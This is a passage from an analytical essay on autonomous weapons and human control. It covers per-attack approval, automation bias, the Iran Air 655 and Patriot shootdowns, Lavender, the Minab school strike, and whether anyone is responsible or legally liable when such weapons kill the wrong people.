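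Launch is the last stage at which the commander is sure to have control, since recalling the weapon depends on being able to communicate with it. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, asks how anyone could regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas, and compares such weapons to landmines that remain dangerous after a war. One solution is to let a drone attack only while it keeps receiving a renewal signal, say every six minutes, and have it fly home otherwise. Jamming would then stop the attacks instead of leaving the drone to attack unsupervised. But the enemy could protect its launchers by jamming the signal, so an army in a desperate position would be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

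### Control spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof shows how a routine air strike can differ from the ordinary warfare often assumed in debates about autonomous weapons, where one person looks at a target, thinks about the law and pulls a trigger. Her account, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, draws on research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

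In her example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommendation about which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the release area, the bomb's computer indicates the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch. Satellite signals then guide the bomb. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the legality of the strike.

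In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof argues that meaningful human control is not the only or best way to describe the human role. She describes control as distributed over many people, and sometimes machines, at different steps. If meaningful control had to lie with the person who releases the weapon, an ordinary strike might lack it. She concludes that people should ask how the military organisation controls its critical decisions.

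Ekelhof and the campaigners disagree less than they appear to. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a researcher who helped to develop Article 36's idea of human control says that even its earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon. She also counts the procedures and doctrine around a weapon as part of human control.

Ekelhof's example is still a poor precedent for the drone. The pilot knew little about the compound, but other people had studied it and judged that attacking it would be lawful. Nobody has studied the lorry that the drone finds after its link fails. An organisation can divide knowledge of a target among its members, but someone has to have that knowledge. Distributed control is therefore a much stronger argument for autonomous attacks on targets that people have already examined than for attacks on whatever matches a profile.

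### Approving every attack

Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Human Rights Watch likewise said at a UN consultation in May 2025 that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). The best reason for this is that the facts that make an attack lawful can change until the last moment.

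A calculation shows how much the age of a decision can matter. Suppose a commander has good information about every launcher in the box when the drones take off. At each launcher, something that would make a strike wrong happens on average once every two hours and lasts for the rest of the mission. A bus might break down beside it, for instance, or its crew might surrender. If these events occur at random, the chance that one has happened within t minutes of the last human judgement is:

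1 − e^(−t ÷ 120)

| Age of the last human judgement | Chance that a strike has become wrong |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.2% |
| 6 minutes | 5% |
| 40 minutes | 28% |

If the drones struck 19 launchers at times spread evenly over a 40-minute mission, about 3 of the strikes would come after such a change. Better recognition of launchers would not prevent these mistakes, because all 19 vehicles are launchers. An operator who approved each strike 15 seconds before impact could prevent nearly all of the mistakes, if the picture showed the change and the operator noticed it.

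A person who must approve each attack can also decide against one that the law permits. Leveringhaus observes that soldiers have often held their fire despite orders, and that a weapon with nobody in the loop removes the chance to reconsider.

The strongest objection is that approval can involve very little knowledge. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire a long-range missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the aircraft comes from sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. In a shorter Just Security article, *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, they warn that a definition would miss what is new about autonomy if it excluded many weapons that armed forces have used without controversy for decades. But if the pilot's decision counts,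 it is hard to see why an operator who approves a target from a blurred picture of a lorry would not be in control too.

One solution is to make the required knowledge depend on the surroundings. A pilot who knows that airliners have left the area may need only a radar track, while the operator of a drone among 980 civilian vehicles needs a clear picture and time to examine it. A rule that required approval but not this knowledge would do little to protect the people in those vehicles. Operators might also fail to use the knowledge they are given, which is a separate problem.

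Requiring approval also means that a jammed drone can't start an attack. Supporters of the requirement may welcome this, but the army then loses its drones' help whenever the enemy has a strong jammer. The lock-on drones in Ukraine reduce this problem, because a pilot chooses the target vehicle before the link fails. If the rest of the flight takes only seconds, the pilot's judgement will rarely be out of date when the drone arrives.

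### Setting limits before launch

The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient human control without anyone approving individual attacks, if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Several governments took a similar view at the 2025 consultation. Germany said people would exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France wanted limits on time, space and objectives, with more direct control during use in some situations.

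An advantage of this position is that jamming can't remove a limit already in the drone. Planners also have time to consult lawyers and study a week of traffic, while an operator with a flickering picture may have ten seconds to decide. If planners find a site where civilians are unlikely to appear, their decision may protect civilians better than an operator's hurried approval would. The case is strongest for targets such as a warship's radar on the open sea, where few reasons to cancel the attack are likely to arise after launch.

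Limits set in advance provide little control if they are too loose. Article 36 made this objection in 2013, and its 2016 paper connects it to the legal duties to verify a target and weigh civilian harm, which apply to each attack. If a commander could treat a month of strikes across a whole province as one attack, a single judgement about the campaign would replace the separate judgements required by law. The campaign might look proportionate overall even if some of its strikes were plainly unlawful.

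Roorda's answer, that commanders must follow the procedure properly, assumes they can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, how easily the enemy could take it over, whether staff could switch it off at once, and how well they are trained. A general who signs the form without understanding these things has followed the procedure but does not satisfy the tracing condition.

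Tight limits answer much of the objection. On the figures above, if a drone had to strike within six minutes of a person's last look at the launcher, the chance that the strike had become wrong would be 5 per cent, instead of 28 per cent after 40 minutes. But when a drone finds a vehicle by itself, there is no earlier human judgement from which to measure the time.

### Command in place of control

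*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, April 2026) proposed replacing the idea of control with that of command. It builds on mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess. Under it, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the result wanted, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Kate Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different proposal, in which people would give a weapon detailed instructions in advance, much as patients do for their medical care.

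Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision gives the enemy a radio link to attack and slows down machines that are valuable partly because they are fast. They also think it is paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them until they can hardly act autonomously. A machine that understood the purpose of its orders might adapt to unforeseen events. For example, a drone sent to destroy launchers so that aircraft could pass safely might turn back if it learned that the flight had been cancelled, whereas a drone given only a target profile and an assigned area would continue to attack.

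A fictional ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital illustrates the proposal. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and instructs the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour during the journey and approves it.

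Most people would want an ambulance to behave like that. But the ambulance is unarmed, and it exceeds its limit when nobody can stop it. The drone might similarly follow a launcher out of its assigned area and into a town, because its mission was to destroy launchers. Approval after the strike would come too late to protect the people living there.

The comparison with human subordinates also fails for decisions about using force. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines, and rely instead on the commander's confidence in a system that people have tested and certified. That confidence may be enough when the system is choosing a road, but a lieutenant given a vague order to clear an area knows that it doesn't permit shooting prisoners, and can face trial for shooting them. A drone has only the version of the commander's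 purpose that its software can represent. Language models have done poorly when given conflicting battlefield reports, which is a reason to keep a drone's freedom to interpret orders narrow.

Command would be more defensible if the machine could use its own initiative only to act more cautiously. A drone that lost its link could hold fire, choose a safer route or abandon the mission, but could not add a target, extend its time or enlarge its area. It could leave its assigned area to return home, but not to attack.

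## Human supervision in practice

Requiring an operator to approve each attack protects civilians only if the operator is more likely to reject an attack on a bus than one on a missile launcher. An operator who can't tell the two apart, or who has stopped trying, still formally makes the decision.

### How much a reviewer adds

The drone flags about 29 of the 1,000 vehicles in the box: 19 air-defence vehicles and about 10 civilian ones. If all the alerts arrive within ten minutes, one operator has about 21 seconds for each. If she rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the real targets, about 95 per cent of the vehicles she approves are real targets, compared with 66 per cent of those the drone flagged.

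| Operator | False alarms rejected | Real targets rejected | Air-defence vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Approved vehicles that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 17.1 | 1.0 | 95% |
| Hurried | 50% | 10% | 17.1 | 4.9 | 78% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| Rejects at random | 10% | 10% | 17.1 | 8.8 | 66% |

An operator who rejects alerts at random turns down targets and civilian vehicles at the same rate, so her approval adds no information. She might still look conscientious, because she rejects about three alerts. To find out whether approval is a judgement or a formality, an army has to know which alerts its operators reject, as well as how many.

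Even the careful operator's approvals are less reliable when real targets are rarer. If civilian vehicles replace 18 of the 20 air-defence vehicles, only 63 per cent of the vehicles she approves will be real targets. She may also reject fewer than 90 per cent of false alarms if she sees only the picture that misled the software, because the pipes on a lorry's roof may mislead her too.

### Iran Air Flight 655

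On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their movements. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the data it recorded were accurate and showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting an identification code consistent with an airliner. But one crew member also received a single military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment set to the distance of the airport, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the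 ground there. He reported the aircraft as an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be an airliner.

Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the screen in front of him. He later said he "had no reason to doubt them". The large displays the captain relied on did not show altitude in real time.

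Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. He was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, doubted that the report was decisive, because so much else about the aircraft was still uncertain.

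Crowe's first public account repeated some of the crew's mistakes. He said the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor, but the inquiry's data contradicted both claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The official inquiry does not support the claim by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this was still a matter for human judgement. Aegis gave the correct altitude and course, but the crew misidentified the aircraft. The medical experts who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, a bias that Arkin hopes robots will avoid.

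### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of a Patriot air-defence system accepted a wrong identification from the machine and shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The radar tracked it correctly, but the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery.

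The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so they also fit a descending aircraft. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power fault unknown to its crew. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers knew little about other aircraft in the area.

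The crew had about one minute to decide, nearly three times as long as the drone's operator has for each alert. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so their approval was close to a formality. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigation also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

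On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the software had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days Patriot units engaged only 9 ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

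This is a more extreme form of the drone's problem of rare targets. If the system had misclassified one in 10,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine correct ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false despite the low error rate.

The board recommended more oversight and control by operators, who would need the skills to exercise it. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

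### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

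After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most rounds, the person then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

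In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. When the AI advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

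The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were also identifying aircraft in a survey, without the exhaustion and fear of combat.

Kahn and colleagues probably greatly overestimate how often people rejected correct advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, which would make too much distrust far more common than too much trust. The 702 people each played five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which would produce about 1,560 rounds with advice. The analysis contains 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, and to count people who rightly kept that answer as having rejected the advice.

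Better software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the drone's false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent, an operator might correctly approve 19 launchers before the first bus appeared. The improvement would still be worth having, because even if she stopped checking, she would approve about one civilian vehicle, the same number as the careful operator with the worse classifier.

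### Lavender

People also review the proposals of decision-support systems such as Project Maven. The most disputed of these systems is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army adopted its results after checking a sample and finding them about 90 per cent accurate. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, and the investigation reported that the main check was confirming that the target was a man.

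If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex would catch the women among them but none of the men, so it would protect a civilian man on the list no more than review by the operator who approves everything.

The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people cleared for attack, and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report from December 2024, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They say the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders chose to require.

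Outsiders can't settle this without records of how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected. The two explanations call for different remedies. Reviewers who had only seconds needed more time, but if commanders accepted weak evidence, a reviewer with an hour could have correctly applied the commanders' standard and still approved an attack on a civilian.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. According to Air Force Times, the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

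There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. In March, people with knowledge of the case told The Washington Post (2026) that the Pentagon's initial investigation pointed to the US military, and that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, as of July, the administration had not directly accepted blame. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

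American officials have also confirmed that they used AI widely in the campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, helped them identify priority targets and choose weapons. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, while The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

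What AI contributed to the strike on the school is still in dispute:

- In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes a missed note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and computer systems that did not share information.
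- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this under a headline that goes further than the findings.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was giving his opinion, not an official finding.

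These accounts could all be broadly true. Software may have recommended the site from an outdated record, and a person may then have approved it without re-examining it. The school had its own website, so even a brief independent check might have revealed the mistake.

The number of strikes alone does not show that reviewers were rushed. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and staff may have prepared some of the files long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing work.

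Fewer people were available to challenge assumptions. The civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Top commanders had opposed the cuts to the wider programme, and by August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

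Supporters of these systems hope that better information will reduce civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced them. Civilian harm there increased after the US military introduced AI, though this does not prove that the software caused the increase.

### How jamming and speed squeeze out supervision

If jamming cuts the drone's link for four of the ten minutes, the operator has about 12 seconds per alert instead of 21, or about 4 if she supervises three such drones. The pictures that get through may be blurred or late, so she might approve a strike on a launcher without seeing the bus that has just stopped beside it. An army that loses many attacks to jamming has a strong reason to let its drones strike without approval.

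Sometimes the enemy determines how much time there is to decide. Patriot's designers automated so much because a crew facing a missile can't postpone the decision. The school in Minab, by contrast, had stood in the same place for years. Planners may have wanted to surprise the neighbouring base on the first day of the war, but they could have checked the site in the weeks before.

Commanders also choose speed because software makes it possible. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the work for which a targeting cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army can use the labor this saves to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

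### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Slower approval helps only if the drone holds fire until someone approves the attack. If the operator took a minute over each alert, she could review 10 of the 29 in ten minutes. At the careful operator's rates, she would approve attacks on about 6 air-defence vehicles and 0.3 civilian ones. But if the drone attacked unless someone stopped it, it would also strike the 19 vehicles she had not reviewed, about 6 of them civilian.

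The Tornado inquiry is good evidence that a short delay can save lives when new information is on its way. The experiments support this less strongly. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

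**Training** probably works best when it includes the machine's mistakes. In the nine-country study, each practice round that a person got right was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in their likelihood of changing their answer after AI advice. The Patriot crew had completed training that concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The drone's operators would need to practise on lorries with pipes on the roof as well as on launchers.

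Two experiments tried to convey uncertainty by telling some participants that the source of the advice had been extensively tested and others that it was still being tested. The results were mixed. In the nine-country study, this changed the rate of switching by less than 2 percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, switching in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the source was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the description gave the cadets no information about its accuracy. A supplier could win the same trust by exaggerating its testing. Neither experiment showed participants how likely each piece of advice was to be right.

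Asking the operator for a judgement before showing the machine's may help more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people think critically and check the machine's output independently. Both experiments asked for an answer before giving any advice, so they may understate the bias of an operator who sees the label "air-defence vehicle" from the start. The drone could send an unlabelled picture, record the operator's answer and then show its own label.

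An army could also test its operators while they work. Some airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. Drone software could mix pictures of known civilian vehicles into its alerts, with no weapon connected to the operator's response. If an operator approved strikes on most of these vehicles, her commander would learn, before anyone died as a result, that her approval had become a formality.

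## Responsibility for wrongful deaths

When a drone kills the wrong people, the operator who approved the strike is the easiest person to blame, even if her approval had become a formality. If a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, it may not be fair to blame anyone. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it makes such weapons unethical.

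### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has made no mistake about the facts. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to try instead. His argument has four premises:

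- **Someone must be responsible for deaths in war.** Sparrow considers this the least respect we owe an enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for his death and why he died. Without it, nobody could enforce the rules of war either. He accepts that accidents happen, but not weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible.
- **The programmer isn't responsible.** The supplier may have warned the army about the weapon's limitations. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
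- **The commander isn't responsible.** Orders influence the machine but do not determine what it does. If it really chooses its own targets, blaming the commander means blaming him for decisions he did not control.
- **The machine isn't responsible.** Responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way that moves us. If a machine could suffer like that, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it.

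Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong. An army could punish the commander anyway, but that would remedy the injustice to the victims by treating him unjustly.

### How autonomous the weapon must be

Sparrow's argument applies to a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values, and revises them as it learns, but is not developed enough to be held responsible itself. He compares it to a child soldier, who makes real choices without fully understanding what they mean morally. The argument does not apply to a weapon that merely misses sometimes. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and he thinks the same is true of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007.

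Phalanx and Harpy are far below this level, and so is the drone in the example, although its neural network may be hard to understand. The drone strikes a bus because it has misclassified the bus, and it has no aims that could lead it to prefer buses. Language models that plan attacks come closer, because they can take account of considerations nobody listed. But people still set their tasks. In tests, their answers changed with the wording of the instructions, which is evidence of unreliability more than of aims of their own.

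Sparrow adds that the problem can arise even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may rely on software that turns radar data into icons for friend and foe, and if an icon is wrong, it may be unfair to blame the pilot. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was in a similar position, but there were others to blame, because people had written the faulty classification criteria and trained the crew to trust them.

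### Who could answer instead

Leveringhaus objects that the argument too readily excuses those who deploy the weapon. They know it may do something they can't foresee, and they choose to expose people to that risk. Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa and armed them. He is responsible for the killings they committed, because it is at least negligent to give weapons to anyone who lacks the competence to use them.

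This is a good answer to Sparrow's own example. An army that launches a machine capable of killing prisoners because they are too burdensome to hold has been reckless, and its commanders deserve blame for what follows. The answer is less satisfying when the commander was careful. Suppose he sends the drone only to a fenced airfield, where a flagged vehicle is 98 per cent likely to be a launcher, and the drone kills a civilian lorry driver. If the risk was justified, calling him guilty of the driver's death would punish him for bad luck.

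*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) separates a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame, from accountability gaps, in which nobody can explain the decision to the people affected or to the public. The airfield case leaves a culpability gap but need not leave an accountability gap, because the person who launched the drone can still explain why he did. Much of what Sparrow thinks we owe the victim's relatives is explanation, such as the reasons for the death.

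According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer would share responsibility more widely, arguing that anyone who risked the harm or contributed to it slightly can be accountable. Oimann replies that this confuses different responsibilities. An engineer may be responsible for a careless design, but Sparrow asks who is responsible for the attack. She also points out that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves, so a reckless commander is no less responsible because 30 engineers were careless too.

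Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that someone who understands the risks, such as an officer, could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. This guarantees a person to hold to account, but volunteering for punishment does not make anyone guilty, and no court would let a mother serve her son's prison sentence. An army might also press a junior officer to agree. The proposal works better for duties that a person can take on by promising, such as explaining each strike and grounding the fleet after a mistake.

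Simpson and Müller compare robots with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a standard that balances cost against danger, officials inspect it and drivers obey the weight limit. If a 7-ton lorry brings down a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the bridge met a reasonable standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Society could likewise set a tolerable failure rate for weapons. They mention attacking one non-combatant for every 100 combatants as a rate that could be permissible. The drone does far worse. It attacks about 10 civilian vehicles for every 19 targets, or 1 for every 19 with the better classifier.

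Simpson and Müller argue that an autonomous weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk must be as low as technology allows. One objection is that people under a drone, unlike people who cross a bridge, have not accepted its risks and do not benefit from it. They reply that those people do benefit if the drone replaces more dangerous soldiers. That benefit disappears if the drones lead to enough extra attacks.

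A tolerable failure rate would also be hard to enforce. Simpson and Müller point out that it takes figures for many patients to show whether a malaria drug causes hallucinations too often. In the same way, one wrongful strike on a bus can't show whether a fleet of drones exceeds the tolerable rate. The army would hold the figures, and it could describe every wrongful strike as one of the rare failures it had allowed for. Bo (2025) adds in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that governments disagree about how much error is acceptable.

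Leveringhaus also questions whether a responsibility gap would make the weapon wrong to use. In one tradition of just war theory, the permissibility of an attack depends on whether the target is liable to it, whoever or whatever carries it out. If a machine destroys a launcher that is about to fire on a city, the machine's inability to answer for the attack does not wrong the launcher's crew. This argument is convincing for justified killings, but it doesn't help the family of a civilian whom the machine should never have attacked.

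The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller's reply does cover those cases. Soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake without anyone being guilty of a crime, so he thinks a gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. Bo responds that the existing gap is not inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can blame the commander for a low casualty estimate while the commander blames the intelligence, each believing that someone else caused the deaths. Software adds more people to this chain, so it could widen the gap even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

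Sparrow's argument therefore does not show that using today's weapons is wrong. It is still reasonable to hold armies to his first premise, because they decide whether anyone understands a weapon well enough to be held responsible for what it does.

### Why most mistakes are not war crimes

Governments agree that accountability cannot pass to a machine (ICRC, 2023), but a court may still be unable to convict anyone. The most relevant war crime is intentionally attacking civilians. A soldier who sincerely believes that a bus is a missile launcher does not intend to attack civilians, even if he is careless. The law reserves its most serious charges for people who choose to do wrong, partly because soldiers must often act quickly on poor information.

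Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, most crimes require intent and knowledge. Being practically certain that civilians will die can be enough, but knowingly risking their deaths generally isn't. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the court confirmed this narrow reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Additional Protocol I is broader because lawyers have read its word "wilfully" to include recklessness.

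In the case of the drone over the box, the commander's legal responsibility could depend on how many strikes he orders. If he orders one strike on a flagged vehicle, knowing that it has a 34 per cent chance of being civilian, he runs a serious risk of killing civilians. If he orders strikes on all 29 flagged vehicles, he can be practically certain that some are civilian. A prosecutor could argue that this near-certainty amounts to intent, even though he did not know which vehicles were civilian.

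An earlier article, *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022), identifies other obstacles. Failing to verify a target breaks the law of war but is not in itself a war crime under either treaty. The Rome Statute also may not cover an operator who fails to stop an attack, since it refers to "directing" or "launching" one. This uncertainty matters more as people move from firing weapons to supervising them. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system.

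Command responsibility covers crimes by a commander's subordinates. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over them, had the required knowledge of their crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. For example, a commander could be guilty if he ignored reports that his operators were approving strikes on vehicles they knew to be ambulances.

The drone itself is not a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. Spadaro points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine requires a relationship between people, which is different from control over a weapon. If an operator approved a strike by honest mistake, there may be no crime for which her commander could be held responsible.

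Courts also differ on what the commander must know. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares two standards. In the *Blaškić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected negligence as a basis for liability and required that the commander had information that put him on notice. The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who "should have known". Even that broader standard may not make a commander liable if a fast-acting weapon gives no warning before it causes harm.

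### When states and suppliers must pay

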